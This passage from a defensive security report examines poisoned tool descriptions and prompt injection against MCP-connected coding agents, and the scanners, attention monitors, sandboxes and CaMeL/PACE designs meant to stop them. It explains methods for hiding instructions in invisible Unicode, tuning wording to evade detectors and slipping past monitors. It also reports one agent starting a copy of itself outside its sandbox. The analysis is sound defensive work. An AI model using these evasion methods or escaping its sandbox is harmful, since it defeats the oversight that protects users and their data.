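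Pinning is therefore safe only if someone is responsible for updating the pinned versions. Lagermann told Zorz that the servers he maintains are checked for known vulnerabilities every night, and that he updates any affected server the next morning and records the change. A small company like the parcel company may not manage that by hand, but it could automate the check and have a person approve each update. It could also wait a few days before accepting updates other than security fixes, since other people often discover malicious releases within hours. The exception for security fixes needs some care, because an attacker can describe a malicious release as one.

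### Remote servers with an unchanged description

None of these controls covers what a remote server does with the data it receives. The volume server could return correct volumes for a year and then start storing whatever the agent writes in the "remark" field. The tool's name, description and schema would stay the same, so its hash would still match and an ETDI signature would still be valid. The server could also add injected text to its results, which the model reads but a hash of the definitions doesn't cover.

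Testing the server periodically gives only limited reassurance. The publisher can see which customer is calling, so it could behave honestly towards everyone except one target, or behave honestly whenever a caller appears to be running a test.

If the publisher releases the server's code, the parcel company can run its own copy and use a lockfile to guarantee that the code stays at the version it approved. This doesn't work for a service that depends on the publisher's own data, such as live customs rates. In that case, the company can keep private data out of the calls and restrict what the agent may do after reading the replies.

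## Checking configuration text before the model reads it

A hash of a tool's definition shows whether the text has changed since a developer approved it, but not whether the approved text was safe. A person or a program has to examine the text to determine that.

### What an approval screen leaves out

Huang and colleagues found that five of the seven agent programs they tested did no static checks on the definitions that servers sent, so that checking is left to the user. Some programs show the descriptions on a settings page during setup, but much of this text is hard to see later, when the agent asks to use a tool.

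*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, July 2026) shows how an attacker could hide text in tool metadata from even a careful user. The method uses the TAG block, a set of 128 characters that Unicode originally provided for marking the language of a text. Most of them correspond to ordinary keyboard characters, but common fonts have no image for them, so the screen shows nothing, not even an empty box. The model still receives their character codes.

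Rashidi built a malicious MCP server with eight attacks, one of which used TAG characters. All eight texts reached the client intact, ready to go to the model. Four got past a simple keyword filter, and only the TAG text was also missing from the approval view, which showed only a short description about formatting code. The results were identical with three Python server libraries. This is weaker evidence than three independent libraries would provide, because two belong to the same official development kit and the third borrows its message formats.

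Rashidi's "approval view" was a function that removed invisible characters, so the TAG text was certain not to appear in it. Rashidi didn't test any real approval dialog, but the argument about fonts is still a good reason to expect the same result in real programs.

Rashidi didn't test any models either, so the study doesn't show whether one would act on the hidden text. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, Unicode-encoded text succeeded in 0 of 209 runs, so text that a reviewer misses can also fail to influence the model.

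Zero successes in 209 runs doesn't rule out the attack for other models or encodings. If the runs had been independent, they would put the true success rate below about 1.4%. But they all repeat a single scenario, so they show little about differently written attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli describe this class of attack as using zero-width characters or characters that control text direction, not the TAG block.

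Whether a model can read hidden text could depend heavily on the encoding. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) describes a zero-width scheme that writes each letter in binary, so a 12-character message needs 96 invisible characters. The TAG block needs only 12, and a model that can't decode the binary might still read them. According to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), security researchers have documented several leading models following TAG-encoded instructions since 2024. Hidden characters also worked in Pillar's 2025 rules file. *Reverse CAPTCHA* also tests models given a hint or full decoding rules. An attacker could try to put such help in another tool's description, though a reviewer might notice it.

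An agent program can close this gap even if nobody knows which models are vulnerable. Rashidi proposes that approval screens show a visible placeholder for any character the font can't display, or refuse the definition. Banning every invisible character would be too broad, since Persian, for example, needs one of the zero-width characters, but a tool description has very little use for the TAG block.

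This wouldn't help with text that is visible but looks harmless. Another of Rashidi's attacks set a test tool's default options to switch off its sandbox. A reviewer could see the whole setting and still approve it without understanding what it did.

### Pattern scanners

Shaikh and Montaruli also wrote a scanner that checks descriptions when the agent program first receives them. They ran it on their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten MCP servers.

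| Rule | Attack scenarios rejected | Harmless descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A command followed by a tool name or web address | 20 of 45 | 6 of 125 |
| Encoded text | 0 of 45 | 1 of 125 |
| More than 500 characters | 2 of 45 | 3 of 125 |
| Any of the three | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 9 of 125 (7.2%) |

Only the first rule was useful. The rule for encoded text looked for two common formats, but the attackers used a third. In some of the 25 missed scenarios, the injected text was outside the description, for instance in a tool's result. In others, it was phrased as a policy or written in another language.

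The scanner missed some of the most effective attacks. Text in Chinese or German that presented stealing a file as a compliance step worked in 66.0% of runs, and the scanner missed some attacks in other languages.

Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that named another tool on the same server, for example to recommend a different tool for reading text files. A better rule might flag only references to other servers' tools. It would still catch some attempts to steer a trusted email tool, but a malicious server could avoid it by directing the model to another of its own tools.

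A false alarm rate of 7.2% may sound tolerable, but it becomes a serious problem when poisoned descriptions are rare. Suppose a registry holds 100,000 descriptions and 100 of them are poisoned:

- The scanner catches 44.4% of the 100 poisoned descriptions, or about 44.
- It also flags 7.2% of the 99,900 harmless ones, or about 7,200.
- Only 44 of roughly 7,240 alarms are real, which is about 0.6%.

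At two minutes per alarm, a reviewer would spend about 240 hours finding those 44, and the other 56 would still be in the registry. For half of the alarms to be real, the scanner would have to flag no more than about one in every 2,250 harmless descriptions.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 100. Huang and colleagues cite a study that found signs of tool poisoning in 5.5% of 1,899 open-source servers. If 5.5% of descriptions were poisoned, about a quarter of the alarms would be real. But the study counted servers rather than descriptions, and some of its detections may have been false alarms.

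False alarms are less of a problem for a small company than for a registry. If the parcel company adds a server with 20 tools, it can expect one or two false alarms, and a developer can read the flagged descriptions in a few minutes. The greater danger is that the developer will treat a clean result as proof of safety, even though the scanner missed more than half of the attacks.

Instruction files are harder to scan this way, because a rule that looks for commands would flag much of any normal CLAUDE.md.

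### Wording tuned to pass a detector

A scanner can use a language model to judge a description instead of searching for fixed patterns, so it can recognise a suspicious request in unfamiliar wording or another language. But attackers can use models too. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for wording that such a detector does not flag.

Their system produces what they call implicit tool poisoning. As in some of the MCPTox cases, the agent never calls the poisoned tool, but its description leads the agent to misuse a trusted one. The wording resembles a routine compliance policy, with nothing openly malicious in it. The system works in rounds:

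1. An attacker model writes five versions of the description.
2. A detector model labels each version as harmless or malicious and gives its reasons.
3. An evaluator model receives the description with several ordinary user requests. A version scores points when the evaluator calls the tool that the attacker wants, and loses points if the detector flagged it.
4. The best version goes back to the attacker model with the detector's reasons, for up to three rounds.

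Li and colleagues then tested the tuned descriptions on two detection methods. With o1-mini as the underlying model, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard caught 17.2% of the handwritten attacks from MCPTox but only 1.0% of the tuned ones. The other method caught 77.4% of the handwritten attacks and 31.4% of the tuned ones. The descriptions had been tuned against a small model, Qwen3-8b, so an attacker may not need a copy of the defender's scanner to get past it.

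The tuned descriptions were also better at influencing agents. The attack success rate rose by more than ten percentage points in eight of twelve model settings, and from 48.2% to 84.2% for GPT-3.5-turbo. These are old models, and none came from Anthropic, so the results don't show how current agents would respond. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that stronger detector models catch more of the attacks. Even so, a detector's score on handwritten examples is a poor guide to how well it will do against an attacker who can practise.

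### MindGuard and the influences on a tool call

An attacker can disguise the wording of a description, but the description still has to influence the model. *MindGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to detect that influence directly.

When a model writes a token, it gives weights to the earlier tokens, and these weights affect how much each one contributes. This is called attention. MindGuard adds up the attention that a tool call gives to the user's request and to each tool's description. It squares the weights first so that many tiny ones don't add up to a large total, and it removes tokens that attract attention whatever the text is about. For each tool that the model is not calling, it then calculates a ratio:

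```text
                 attention to the uncalled tool
ratio = ---------------------------------------------------
        attention to the request + attention to the called tool
```

Suppose the parcel company's agent is about to send an email. In a normal session, 0.5 of the call's attention might go to the user's request, 0.3 to the email tool and 0.1 to the volume calculator. The calculator's ratio is then 0.1 / (0.5 + 0.3), or about 0.13. If the calculator's description has changed the recipient, the figures might be 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, for a ratio of 1.25. MindGuard would flag the call and identify the calculator as the source. It checks the choice of tool and the arguments separately, so it can catch a wrong recipient even when the email tool was the right choice.

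This check happens later than a scan. The model has already read the poisoned text and written the call, but the agent program can still refuse to carry it out.

Wang and colleagues report average precision of 94% to 99% for MindGuard. Average precision measures how well it ranks poisoned calls above normal ones across all possible thresholds, not the share of alarms that would be right. The normal calls behind those figures came from sessions without any poisoned text. When they came from sessions with a poisoned description that the model had ignored, average precision was 81.6% to 98.1%.

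The results at a fixed threshold are easier to interpret. With Qwen3-8b in reasoning mode, at the strictest threshold reported, MindGuard caught 87.4% of poisoned calls and flagged 0.4% of calls from clean sessions. If 100 of 100,000 calls were poisoned, it would catch about 87 and raise about 400 false alarms, so around 18% of alarms would be real. That is far better than 0.6%, although the 0.6% figure is for descriptions rather than calls.

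MindGuard needs access to the model's attention weights, so a company can use it with an open model on its own machines but not with Claude or GPT through an API. Wang and colleagues mainly intend it for the companies that provide models. They tested it only on fairly small open models, where it added less than a second per call.

The ratio also treats the called tool's own description as a legitimate influence, so it can miss attacks that come from that tool. Wang and colleagues leave calls to the poisoned tool out of their tests because they assume that ordinary permission checks will stop them. But another of Rashidi's attacks used a parameter's description to request the whole conversation, including any passwords. An agent that filled in that parameter would be calling the poisoned tool itself, and MindGuard would treat the description's influence as legitimate.

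### Attackers who know about the detector

An attacker who knew about MindGuard could look for text that changes the call while drawing little of the model's attention. Wang and colleagues argue this would be very hard, because text the model barely attends to should have little effect on it. They acknowledge this is not a proof, and they didn't test such an attack. Their tests predate MCP-ITP. MindGuard might do better than a text scanner against MCP-ITP's descriptions, since it doesn't judge wording, but the published results don't show this.

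*PISanitizer* (2025) describes a related defence that uses attention to find and remove injected text, and reports that it remained effective against adaptive attackers who tried to suppress the attention their text received. The attackers had trouble because they were searching for text that was both effective and inconspicuous, and those goals conflicted. *PIShield* (2025) reports a low miss rate against adaptive attacks for a detector that uses other internal signals.

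These results support the argument for MindGuard, but the developers of each defence also chose the attacks used to test it, and neither defence is specific to tool descriptions. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that attackers with full knowledge of existing jailbreak detectors, which look for attempts to make a model break its own rules, could reduce the share of attacks those detectors caught to almost zero.

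A detector can also fail when nobody is trying to evade it. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested Attention Tracker, an older method that checks whether attention has moved away from the user's task. It had worked well on short texts, but on realistic agent tasks with long tool results it did little better than chance for most model families. Kawasaki and Lee improved it by weighting parts of the model's attention differently, but it still performed poorly on these tasks when its training examples came from elsewhere. Their sample of agent tasks was small, and MindGuard works differently, but the results are a good reason to test MindGuard on more than the two datasets that Wang and colleagues used.

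### Replacing the supplied description

Instead of trying to recognise bad descriptions, an agent program could discard all of them and use its own. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTDESC*, built a system that writes a new description from a tool's source code. It works in three stages:

1. It finds the code that the tool can actually run and leaves out the rest.
2. It deletes the programmer's comments, shortens long names and removes promotional words from names, since an attacker could hide claims in any of these. A language model then writes a description from what remains.
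3. It turns the statements in the description into small tasks, runs the tool on them and removes any statement that turns out to be false.

Ye and colleagues tried this on 52 tools from 12 MCP servers. Many of the original descriptions were poor, and seven tools had no explanation of their inputs. An agent completed 84.1% of 208 tasks with the original descriptions and an average of 87.7% with the new ones. The system would therefore be useful even if nobody attacked it, which makes it easier to justify than a scanner that mostly produces false alarms. With Gemini 3 Flash, a new description cost about 1.3 cents and took 26 seconds.

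They also applied it to seven published tool poisoning attacks, and none of the malicious or misleading wording remained. They checked only the text and did not run the attacks on an agent.

In a test with an adaptive attacker, a model repeatedly renamed functions and variables in a tool's code to make the tool sound better than an equally good competitor. Over 15 rounds, the agent chose the altered tool between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Ye and colleagues conclude that the system is robust because the rate didn't rise steadily. This conclusion is a little generous, since a real attacker would keep the version that scored 67.4%, although some of that result may be luck. The attacker was also only trying to make the tool more popular, so the test doesn't show whether instructions to steal data could survive in function and variable names.

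The system isn't designed to handle malicious code, such as the code in the postmark-mcp server that copied the emails. It also needs the source code, which rules out most remote servers. The parcel company could write its own descriptions for the few remote tools it uses and have its agent program show the model only those. That would keep the publisher's descriptions away from the model, but the server could still put injected text in its results.

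## Limits enforced outside the model

Scanners and rewritten descriptions make a model less likely to follow injected text. Other defences restrict what can happen when it does. Something outside the model, such as the operating system or a cloud provider, enforces these limits, so an attacker can't get past them just by rewording the injection.

### What enforces each limit

| Limit | What enforces it | What an attacker may still do |
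|---|---|---|
| Sandbox around the agent's commands | The operating system | Read and change whatever the sandbox permits |
| Network allowlist | A proxy outside the sandbox that all traffic must pass through | Send data to any permitted site |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | The service that accepts them | Anything the credential allows until it expires |
| Settings the agent can't write | The operating system or the agent program | Steer the model through instruction files and other text |
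| Centrally managed policy | The agent program, using rules that only administrators can change | Anything the policy permits, or work through another agent that doesn't use it |
| Approval of exact actions | The agent program, which holds each action until a person accepts it | Propose an action that looks normal |

Claude Code's sandbox, described in Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, confines shell commands and every program they start. By default, a command can write only inside the project folder but can read almost the whole computer. The network limit is essential because a command could otherwise read a private key and send it away. The proxy that enforces this limit checks only the name of the site and doesn't inspect the contents of encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data be stolen through it.

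*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) states that this kind of confinement assumes correct allowlists. Even a correct allowlist can permit an action that leaks data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email, where injected text can get the agent to put sensitive data in a plausible message.

Claude Code's sandbox also covers less than many users expect. File tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside it, directly on the user's machine. The University of Vermont tells its staff that the most common mistake is assuming the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads. A company that wants to confine an unfamiliar MCP server has to do so separately, either by starting the server inside Anthropic's open-source sandbox program or by putting it in a container or virtual machine, ideally along with the whole agent.

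Protection also depends on what the agent does when its sandbox fails. By default, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without a sandbox if it can't start one. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex on macOS refuses to run a command if the system can't enforce the chosen policy. Refusing is safer but more annoying on a badly configured computer. Neither approach helps if the agent can start a second copy of itself outside the sandbox, as Codex did in Forever Security's test.

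The easiest way to protect credentials is to keep them away from the agent. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the cloud version of Codex runs in two phases. The setup phase installs the project's dependencies, with access to the network and any secrets the user has configured. Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline by default. After that, injected text can't make the agent reveal them, but a malicious package could still steal them during setup.

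Gaire and colleagues write that human approval is the primary and often the only defence against the risks of agents using MCP. Approval works only if the person sees the complete action and the program then carries out exactly that action. Codex always asks for approval before calling an MCP tool that the server has labelled as destructive. This helps with honest servers, but a malicious server can leave out the label.

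### A poisoned description in a confined system

Suppose the parcel company's volume calculator has a poisoned description, and the model follows all of it. The company has prepared for this as follows:

- The calculator's server runs in its own container with no network connection, since it doesn't need one.
- The agent runs in another container that holds the project folder, including a file of customer records for testing. The settings files there are read-only.
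- A proxy lets the agent reach only Anthropic's service and GitHub.
- The agent's GitHub token lasts an hour. GitHub's rules for the repository let the agent propose changes but not merge them.
- The agent can send email only after a developer has approved the full recipient and text.

| What the injected text gets the agent to attempt | What happens |
|---|---|
| Read the developer's private SSH key | Stops at the container, which doesn't hold the key |
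| Put the customer records in the calculator's "remark" field | The server receives them but has no network connection to send them on |
| Upload the records to the attacker's website | Stops at the proxy |
| Allow every command in the settings file | Stops at the operating system, which refuses the write |
| Publish a changed version of the website | Stops at GitHub, which refuses the merge |
| Email the records to the attacker | Stops at the developer, who has to notice the address |
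| Push the records to a branch of the public repository | **Succeeds**, because the proxy and the token both allow it |
| Add a line to the website that loads the attacker's script | **Succeeds** inside the project folder |

The limits stop most of the attack, including the worst parts, but the attacker still gets the customer records through a branch the agent pushes. The company can't forbid pushing branches because the agent needs to do it for its job. Aonan Guan used the same route to get credentials out of GitHub's Copilot agent. The best remedy is to keep real customer records out of the project folder.

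The added line does no damage while it stays in the container. If a reviewer merges it, the script will run in visitors' browsers, where none of these limits apply. Injected text could also get the agent to change a test or build script that a developer later runs on an ordinary computer. OpenAI warns about this in its documentation and advises treating changes to such files as sensitive.

The outcome would be worse with a remote calculator because the agent would need permission to contact the publisher's server. Records in the "remark" field would then reach the attacker directly unless a person read and refused that call.

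### Settings files and untrusted folders in late 2026

In its default mode, Codex can write to the project folder, but the .git, .agents and .codex folders inside it are read-only. AGENTS.md isn't on OpenAI's list of protected paths, so injected text could still get Codex to write an instruction there for the next session.

Claude Code asks before it writes to protected paths such as .git and .claude, except in bypassPermissions mode and some planning sessions where that mode is available. This confirmation is weaker protection than a read-only folder because the user may approve a harmful write. Companies can also configure the sandbox to block sandboxed commands from writing to the settings folder.

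Claude Code combines the sandbox lists from all its settings files, which weakens this arrangement. Anthropic says projects can add to the list of writable folders, so a repository can widen the sandbox that should contain it. Administrators can reserve some lists for themselves, including the list of permitted domains.

Codex may start in read-only mode in a folder the user hasn't trusted yet, depending on the set-up. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) reports that Codex doesn't load hooks from untrusted projects. Even in a trusted project, Codex skips each hook until the user has reviewed its exact definition. Codex asks for another review if the definition changes, but this check doesn't cover the contents of a script that the hook starts.

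Datadog found two ways around the hook review. A project's configuration can name an MCP server, which Codex starts as soon as the user trusts the folder. In Claude Code, a project can change where the computer looks for programs, and Datadog used this to make Claude Code run a fake copy of Git from the repository during startup. Datadog reports no fix for either and advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script.

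Other agents give users less information. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* describes a comparison by the security company Adversa AI in May 2026. Gemini CLI's trust prompt listed a project's MCP servers by name, Cursor's mentioned MCP in general terms, and Copilot's didn't mention it. All of them defaulted to "trust".

In Codex and Gemini CLI, as in Claude Code, trusting a folder also covers later changes to it. *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, by the security company Mindgard, reports that the vendors confirmed this is intended. Codex's review of changed hooks is a partial exception.

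Central policy takes some of these decisions away from the user. In Claude Code, neither users nor projects can override managed settings. OpenAI (2026) says its own staff work under similar rules, which keep Codex inside the sandbox and require approval for unfamiliar domains. OpenAI also keeps login credentials in the operating system's protected store, whereas in the Cursor demonstration they were in a file the agent could read.

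OpenAI lets Codex run some commands outside the sandbox without asking, such as those that show pull requests and container logs. These commands can't change anything, but they give the model text that strangers may have written. Shah's tests showed how well an injection can work in a log.

Central control also concentrates risk. Claude Code's remotely managed settings apply to everyone in the organisation, with no separate rules for different groups, so someone who took over an administrator's account could loosen the limits for every developer at once.

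### CaMeL and the origin of data

A network allowlist can permit or block email, but it can't permit an email whose recipient the user chose while blocking one whose recipient came from a stranger's web page. A system has to track where each piece of data came from to make that distinction.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known design of this kind, CaMeL, in 2025. It builds on a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison to split an agent between two models. A planning model decides what to do without ever seeing untrusted data. A quarantined model, which can't use tools, reads that data instead.

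Suppose a developer asks the parcel company's agent to tell the customer behind the latest complaint where their parcel is. CaMeL's planning model turns the request into a short program, roughly like this:

```text
complaint = read_latest_complaint()
number    = quarantined_model("Find the parcel number", complaint)
customer  = look_up_customer(number)
location  = look_up_parcel(number)
send_email(to = customer.address, body = location)
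```

The planning model writes the whole program before anyone opens the complaint, and separate software then runs it line by line. If the complaint contains an instruction to export the customer database, the export doesn't happen, because the program has no line for it. The injected text can at most make the quarantined model return a wrong parcel number.

That can still do harm. If the program had taken the email address from the complaint, an attacker could have chosen who got the message. CaMeL therefore also records the origin of every value and checks a rule before each tool call. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes these rules as small functions that allow or deny a call based on the tool, its inputs and their origins. The parcel company could have a rule that a parcel's location may go only to an address from its own customer database.

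*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that when untrusted data causes a line to be skipped, CaMeL's tracking doesn't mark the variable that the line would have changed, even though the variable's unchanged value can reveal something about that data. *CaMeLoT* adds that a rule checked at each call can't easily express a requirement about the whole run, such as that the agent must eventually delete a temporary copy.

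Several later systems use the same idea. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), FIDES labels data by how secret and how trustworthy it is, and Agent-Sentry checks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive inputs to a tool.

### Security gained and tasks lost

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that when one agent hands parts of a task to others, protecting each agent with CaMeL doesn't protect the whole system.

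In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. Someone had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents correctly handled the database text as untrusted data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and also sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

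Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' extension, fixes this by passing instructions and data between agents separately. They tested it on 949 attack cases per model:

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
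| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

On a separate set of 112 professional tasks without attacks, CaMeL lowered the share that agents completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the completion rate by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for those two models.

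One reason is that the planning model has to write its program before it sees any results. The researchers had to add a description of each tool's output so the program could process it. Planning ahead is particularly awkward for work like repairing a failed deployment, where the next step depends on what the log contains.

These results alone give a company that uses GPT-5.5 little reason to adopt CaMeL, because the company would lose a good deal of completed work and none of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's record of zero successful attacks doesn't show it would resist an attacker who adapts. CaMeL's protection against added tool calls doesn't depend on how persuasive the injection is. That protection is probably worth the lost work for an agent that can make payments, and less clearly so for one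 that drafts code for review.

The tests also ran without rules about where data may go, so they measure protection against injected text that adds or changes actions, but not against text that changes the recipient within a planned action. Adding such rules would give more protection but might block more legitimate work.

### When the configuration is trusted input

CaMeL protects the plan from untrusted data, but someone has to decide which data is untrusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues count both tool descriptions and the user's request as trusted. The planning model needs the tool descriptions to know which tools exist.

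A poisoned tool description would therefore go straight to the planning model. If the model followed it, the program would contain the harmful call from the start, and CaMeL would run that call like any other. A rule about where data may go could still block it, but separating planning from reading wouldn't help. The same applies to an instruction file if the developer treats it as part of the user's request.

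Claude Code has a similar problem in auto mode, where a second model reviews the agent's actions. Anthropic says this reviewer reads the same CLAUDE.md as the agent. This is useful when the file contains a real rule, such as never overwriting a colleague's work, but a planted line claiming that the team has approved a certain upload could mislead both models. A rule in the settings that always requires the user's confirmation avoids this, because Claude Code applies it before the reviewer sees the action. The rule can still miss a command written in an unusual form.

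In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat tool descriptions, MCP schemas and skills as text an attacker may have written. Their example is a skill whose code sends whatever message the model writes. A harmless description might tell the model to use a fixed template, and a malicious one might tell it to include a password. The code is the same in both cases, so inspecting it can't reveal which skill is malicious. A reviewer who relies on the description instead is using the attacker's text to decide whether to trust the attacker, which Li and colleagues call "trust inversion".

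PACE decides on each tool call immediately before it runs. It fixes the call's exact inputs, works out what the call would do, and compares this with the permissions that follow from the user's authenticated request. Text from a tool description can't add to those permissions. PACE also looks for paths by which untrusted text or secrets could have influenced the call.

Across eight benchmarks and three model families, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in another 14. It reduced agents' task completion rate by at most three percentage points, a much smaller loss than CaMeL's, although the tasks were different.

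PACE's mathematical guarantees apply to a strict version, but the tests used a looser one that can restore or repair a blocked call. An attacker who adapted to the defence failed in all 30 attempts, but even if the attempts were independent, that result is consistent with a true success rate of nearly 10%. PACE's check for copied secrets can also miss a secret that the model has paraphrased or translated.

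PACE also depends on how specific the user's request is. "Email this invoice to Anna" makes it fairly clear what the agent may do, but "fix the deployment" doesn't. Developers write instruction files partly to supply the missing details, and a system that gives those files no authority has to get the details from the user some other way.

### Which layers existing defences cover

The survey by Rostamzadeh and colleagues sorts 49 kinds of attack by the layer where a defence could first stop them. For each of 13 defences made for MCP, it gives the share of each layer's attacks that the defence covers.

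| Layer | Highest coverage by one defence |
|---|---|
| Registry and supply chain | 100% (ToolHive) |
| Server and its tools | 50% (MCP-Guardian and ToolHive) |
| Network connection | 50% (MCP-Gateway) |
| Model | 44% (MCIP-Guardian and MCP-Guard) |
| Host, the application that decides whether a call goes ahead | 38% (MCP-Gateway) |
| Client, the component that exchanges messages with servers | 36% (three defences) |

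A defence "covers" a type of attack here if it is in a position to stop it, whether or not anyone has measured it doing so. The figures are therefore best read as showing where people have built defences. Ten of the 13 defences cover no attacks on the network connection. The low figure for the host is a concern because most of the limits described above belong there.

The supply chain result is hard to interpret. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe that layer as underdefended, yet they list ToolHive as covering it fully in their summary and as covering none of the same attacks in their more detailed table.

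None of the 13 defences covers control-flow hijacking, the survey's term for injected text changing the sequence of an agent's tool calls. CaMeL, which isn't among the 13, prevents this when the text comes from untrusted data. Shaikh and Montaruli also note that nobody has yet built capability-based designs or isolation models borrowed from operating systems specifically for MCP.

### Approval fatigue and lost automation

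The simplest limit is to ask a person to approve every action, but people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue and gives it as a reason for using a sandbox. Claude Code can run commands inside the sandbox without asking, so the user sees fewer prompts and may pay more attention to each. However, nobody checks the edits those commands make to the project.

Codex can also send approval requests to a second model instead of the user. OpenAI says that this reviewer checks for data theft, credential searches and destructive actions, and that requests it can't process don't go ahead. It sees only actions that already need approval, so ordinary work inside the sandbox isn't delayed. This reduces interruptions, but a model again decides whether an action can run outside the sandbox, and an attacker can try to mislead that model too.

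Every limit also prevents some useful work. An agent without a network connection can't install a missing package or read current documentation. Codex reduces this problem by searching a stored index of the web, which exposes it to less malicious text than live pages would. Docker doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, so Anthropic suggests letting Docker commands run outside it, which is a large exception because Docker can control so much of the machine.

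The parcel company should probably let the agent work freely in a disposable container and require a developer's approval only for actions with effects outside it, such as sending email or contacting a new site. A developer is more likely to read approval requests carefully when there are a few a week than when there are dozens a day about running tests.

In a build pipeline, nobody is available to approve an agent's actions. OpenAI's suggested configuration for pipelines lets Codex only read files and never requests approval. An agent that sorts bug reports could work with little more than read access, but one that repairs the code could not.

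## Who is responsible for checking

Confining an agent limits the harm once malicious text has reached the model, but several parties could check a poisoned tool description before then. A registry may list the server, a framework or agent program fetches the description, and the maintainers of MCP write the rules that both are meant to follow. When researchers reported that nobody was checking, the organisations they contacted mostly replied that another party was responsible.

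### The case for each party

| Who could check | Best argument for giving them the job | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The protocol's maintainers | One change to the standard or its development kits could protect every product built on them | They can write rules but can't make other people's programs follow them |
| The framework's developers | Every description passes through their code, and a simple check costs almost nothing | They don't know which servers an application has reason to trust |
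| The agent program's developers | The program sees the description, the proposed call and the user's answer, and can still block the call | Every program needs its own checks |
| The registry | It can inspect a server once and remove it for everyone | A remote server can change after the inspection |
| The model's developer | In tests, the choice of model has mattered far more than the choice of framework | A model's resistance carries no guarantee |
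| The user | Only the user knows what they wanted and whom they trust | The user often can't see the description |

The case for relying on the model's developer rests on measurements that could quickly go out of date. Shaikh and Montaruli point out that no provider contractually promises any level of resistance to injection. Eight of the model names in their study had no date attached, so the same name may later refer to an updated model that behaves differently. A company that chose a model for its low attack success rate might not notice the change.

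No single party could do all of the checking. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) sorts 38 threats to MCP by the kind of remedy they need. Misleading tool descriptions need checks on the definitions, and injected text in outside data needs isolation in the agent program. Impostor servers and later changes need cryptographic proof of who published what. The other two groups need limits on permissions and monitoring of where data goes.

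### What the MCP specification requires

In the MCP specification, MUST marks a requirement and SHOULD marks a recommendation. In lower case, the same words have only their ordinary meaning.

| Duty | Who has it | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Treat a tool's annotations as untrusted, unless they come from a trusted server | Client | MUST |
| Treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour in general the same way | Not stated | should |
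| Get the user's explicit consent before calling any tool | Agent program | must |
| Let a person refuse tool calls | Agent program | SHOULD |
| Show the user a call's inputs before sending them | Client | SHOULD |
| Validate inputs and clean up outputs | Server | MUST |
| Check a tool's results before the model reads them | Client | SHOULD |

The two lower-case duties come from the specification's overview, which is worded the same in the November 2025 revision and the draft of the July 2026 revision. The overview states that the Model Context Protocol can't enforce its principles on consent and tool safety, and recommends that developers build consent into their own programs.

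Several of the strictest duties fall on servers, which doesn't help when the server is the attacker. A malicious server will ignore the requirement to clean up its outputs, and the specification only recommends that the client check them. It doesn't require anyone to examine a tool description before the model reads it. It does require clients to distrust annotations, but it doesn't specify what they must do differently.

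The maintainers sometimes require clients to inspect tool definitions. Under the July revision, a server can mark inputs for copying into the headers of a web request. A client that uses this type of connection must leave out any tool whose marking breaks the format rules, for example by containing a control character. A program can apply this rule without judgement, but deciding whether a sentence is an attack is much harder.

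Shaikh and Montaruli want the specification to require clients to store a hash of each description and raise an alert when the description changes. This would also require no judgement about the text. Their other proposal, a field stating whether text is a description or an instruction, seems weaker because the attacker's server would fill it in. According to Model Context Protocol, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, raised the same problem about annotations, wondering "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable".

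### The revision of 28 July 2026

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the differences from the November 2025 version. None of them adds a check of tool descriptions or a new duty to obtain consent, but several affect security in other ways:

- **Tool lists** no longer vary from one connection to another, and servers should return the tools in the same order each time. This should make it easier for a client to notice a real change.
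- **Login rules** are stricter. A client may not reuse credentials from one authorisation server with another.
- **Questions during a call** work differently. A server can reply that it needs more information, and the client repeats the call with the user's answer. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to confirm queries that would delete data. That protects against an agent's mistakes, but a malicious server simply wouldn't ask.
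- **Handles** take the place of sessions when a server needs to remember something, such as the contents of a shopping basket. The server gives the model a short string, which the model includes in later calls. The specification advises servers that identify their callers to check the caller's permissions every time, but this advice isn't binding.

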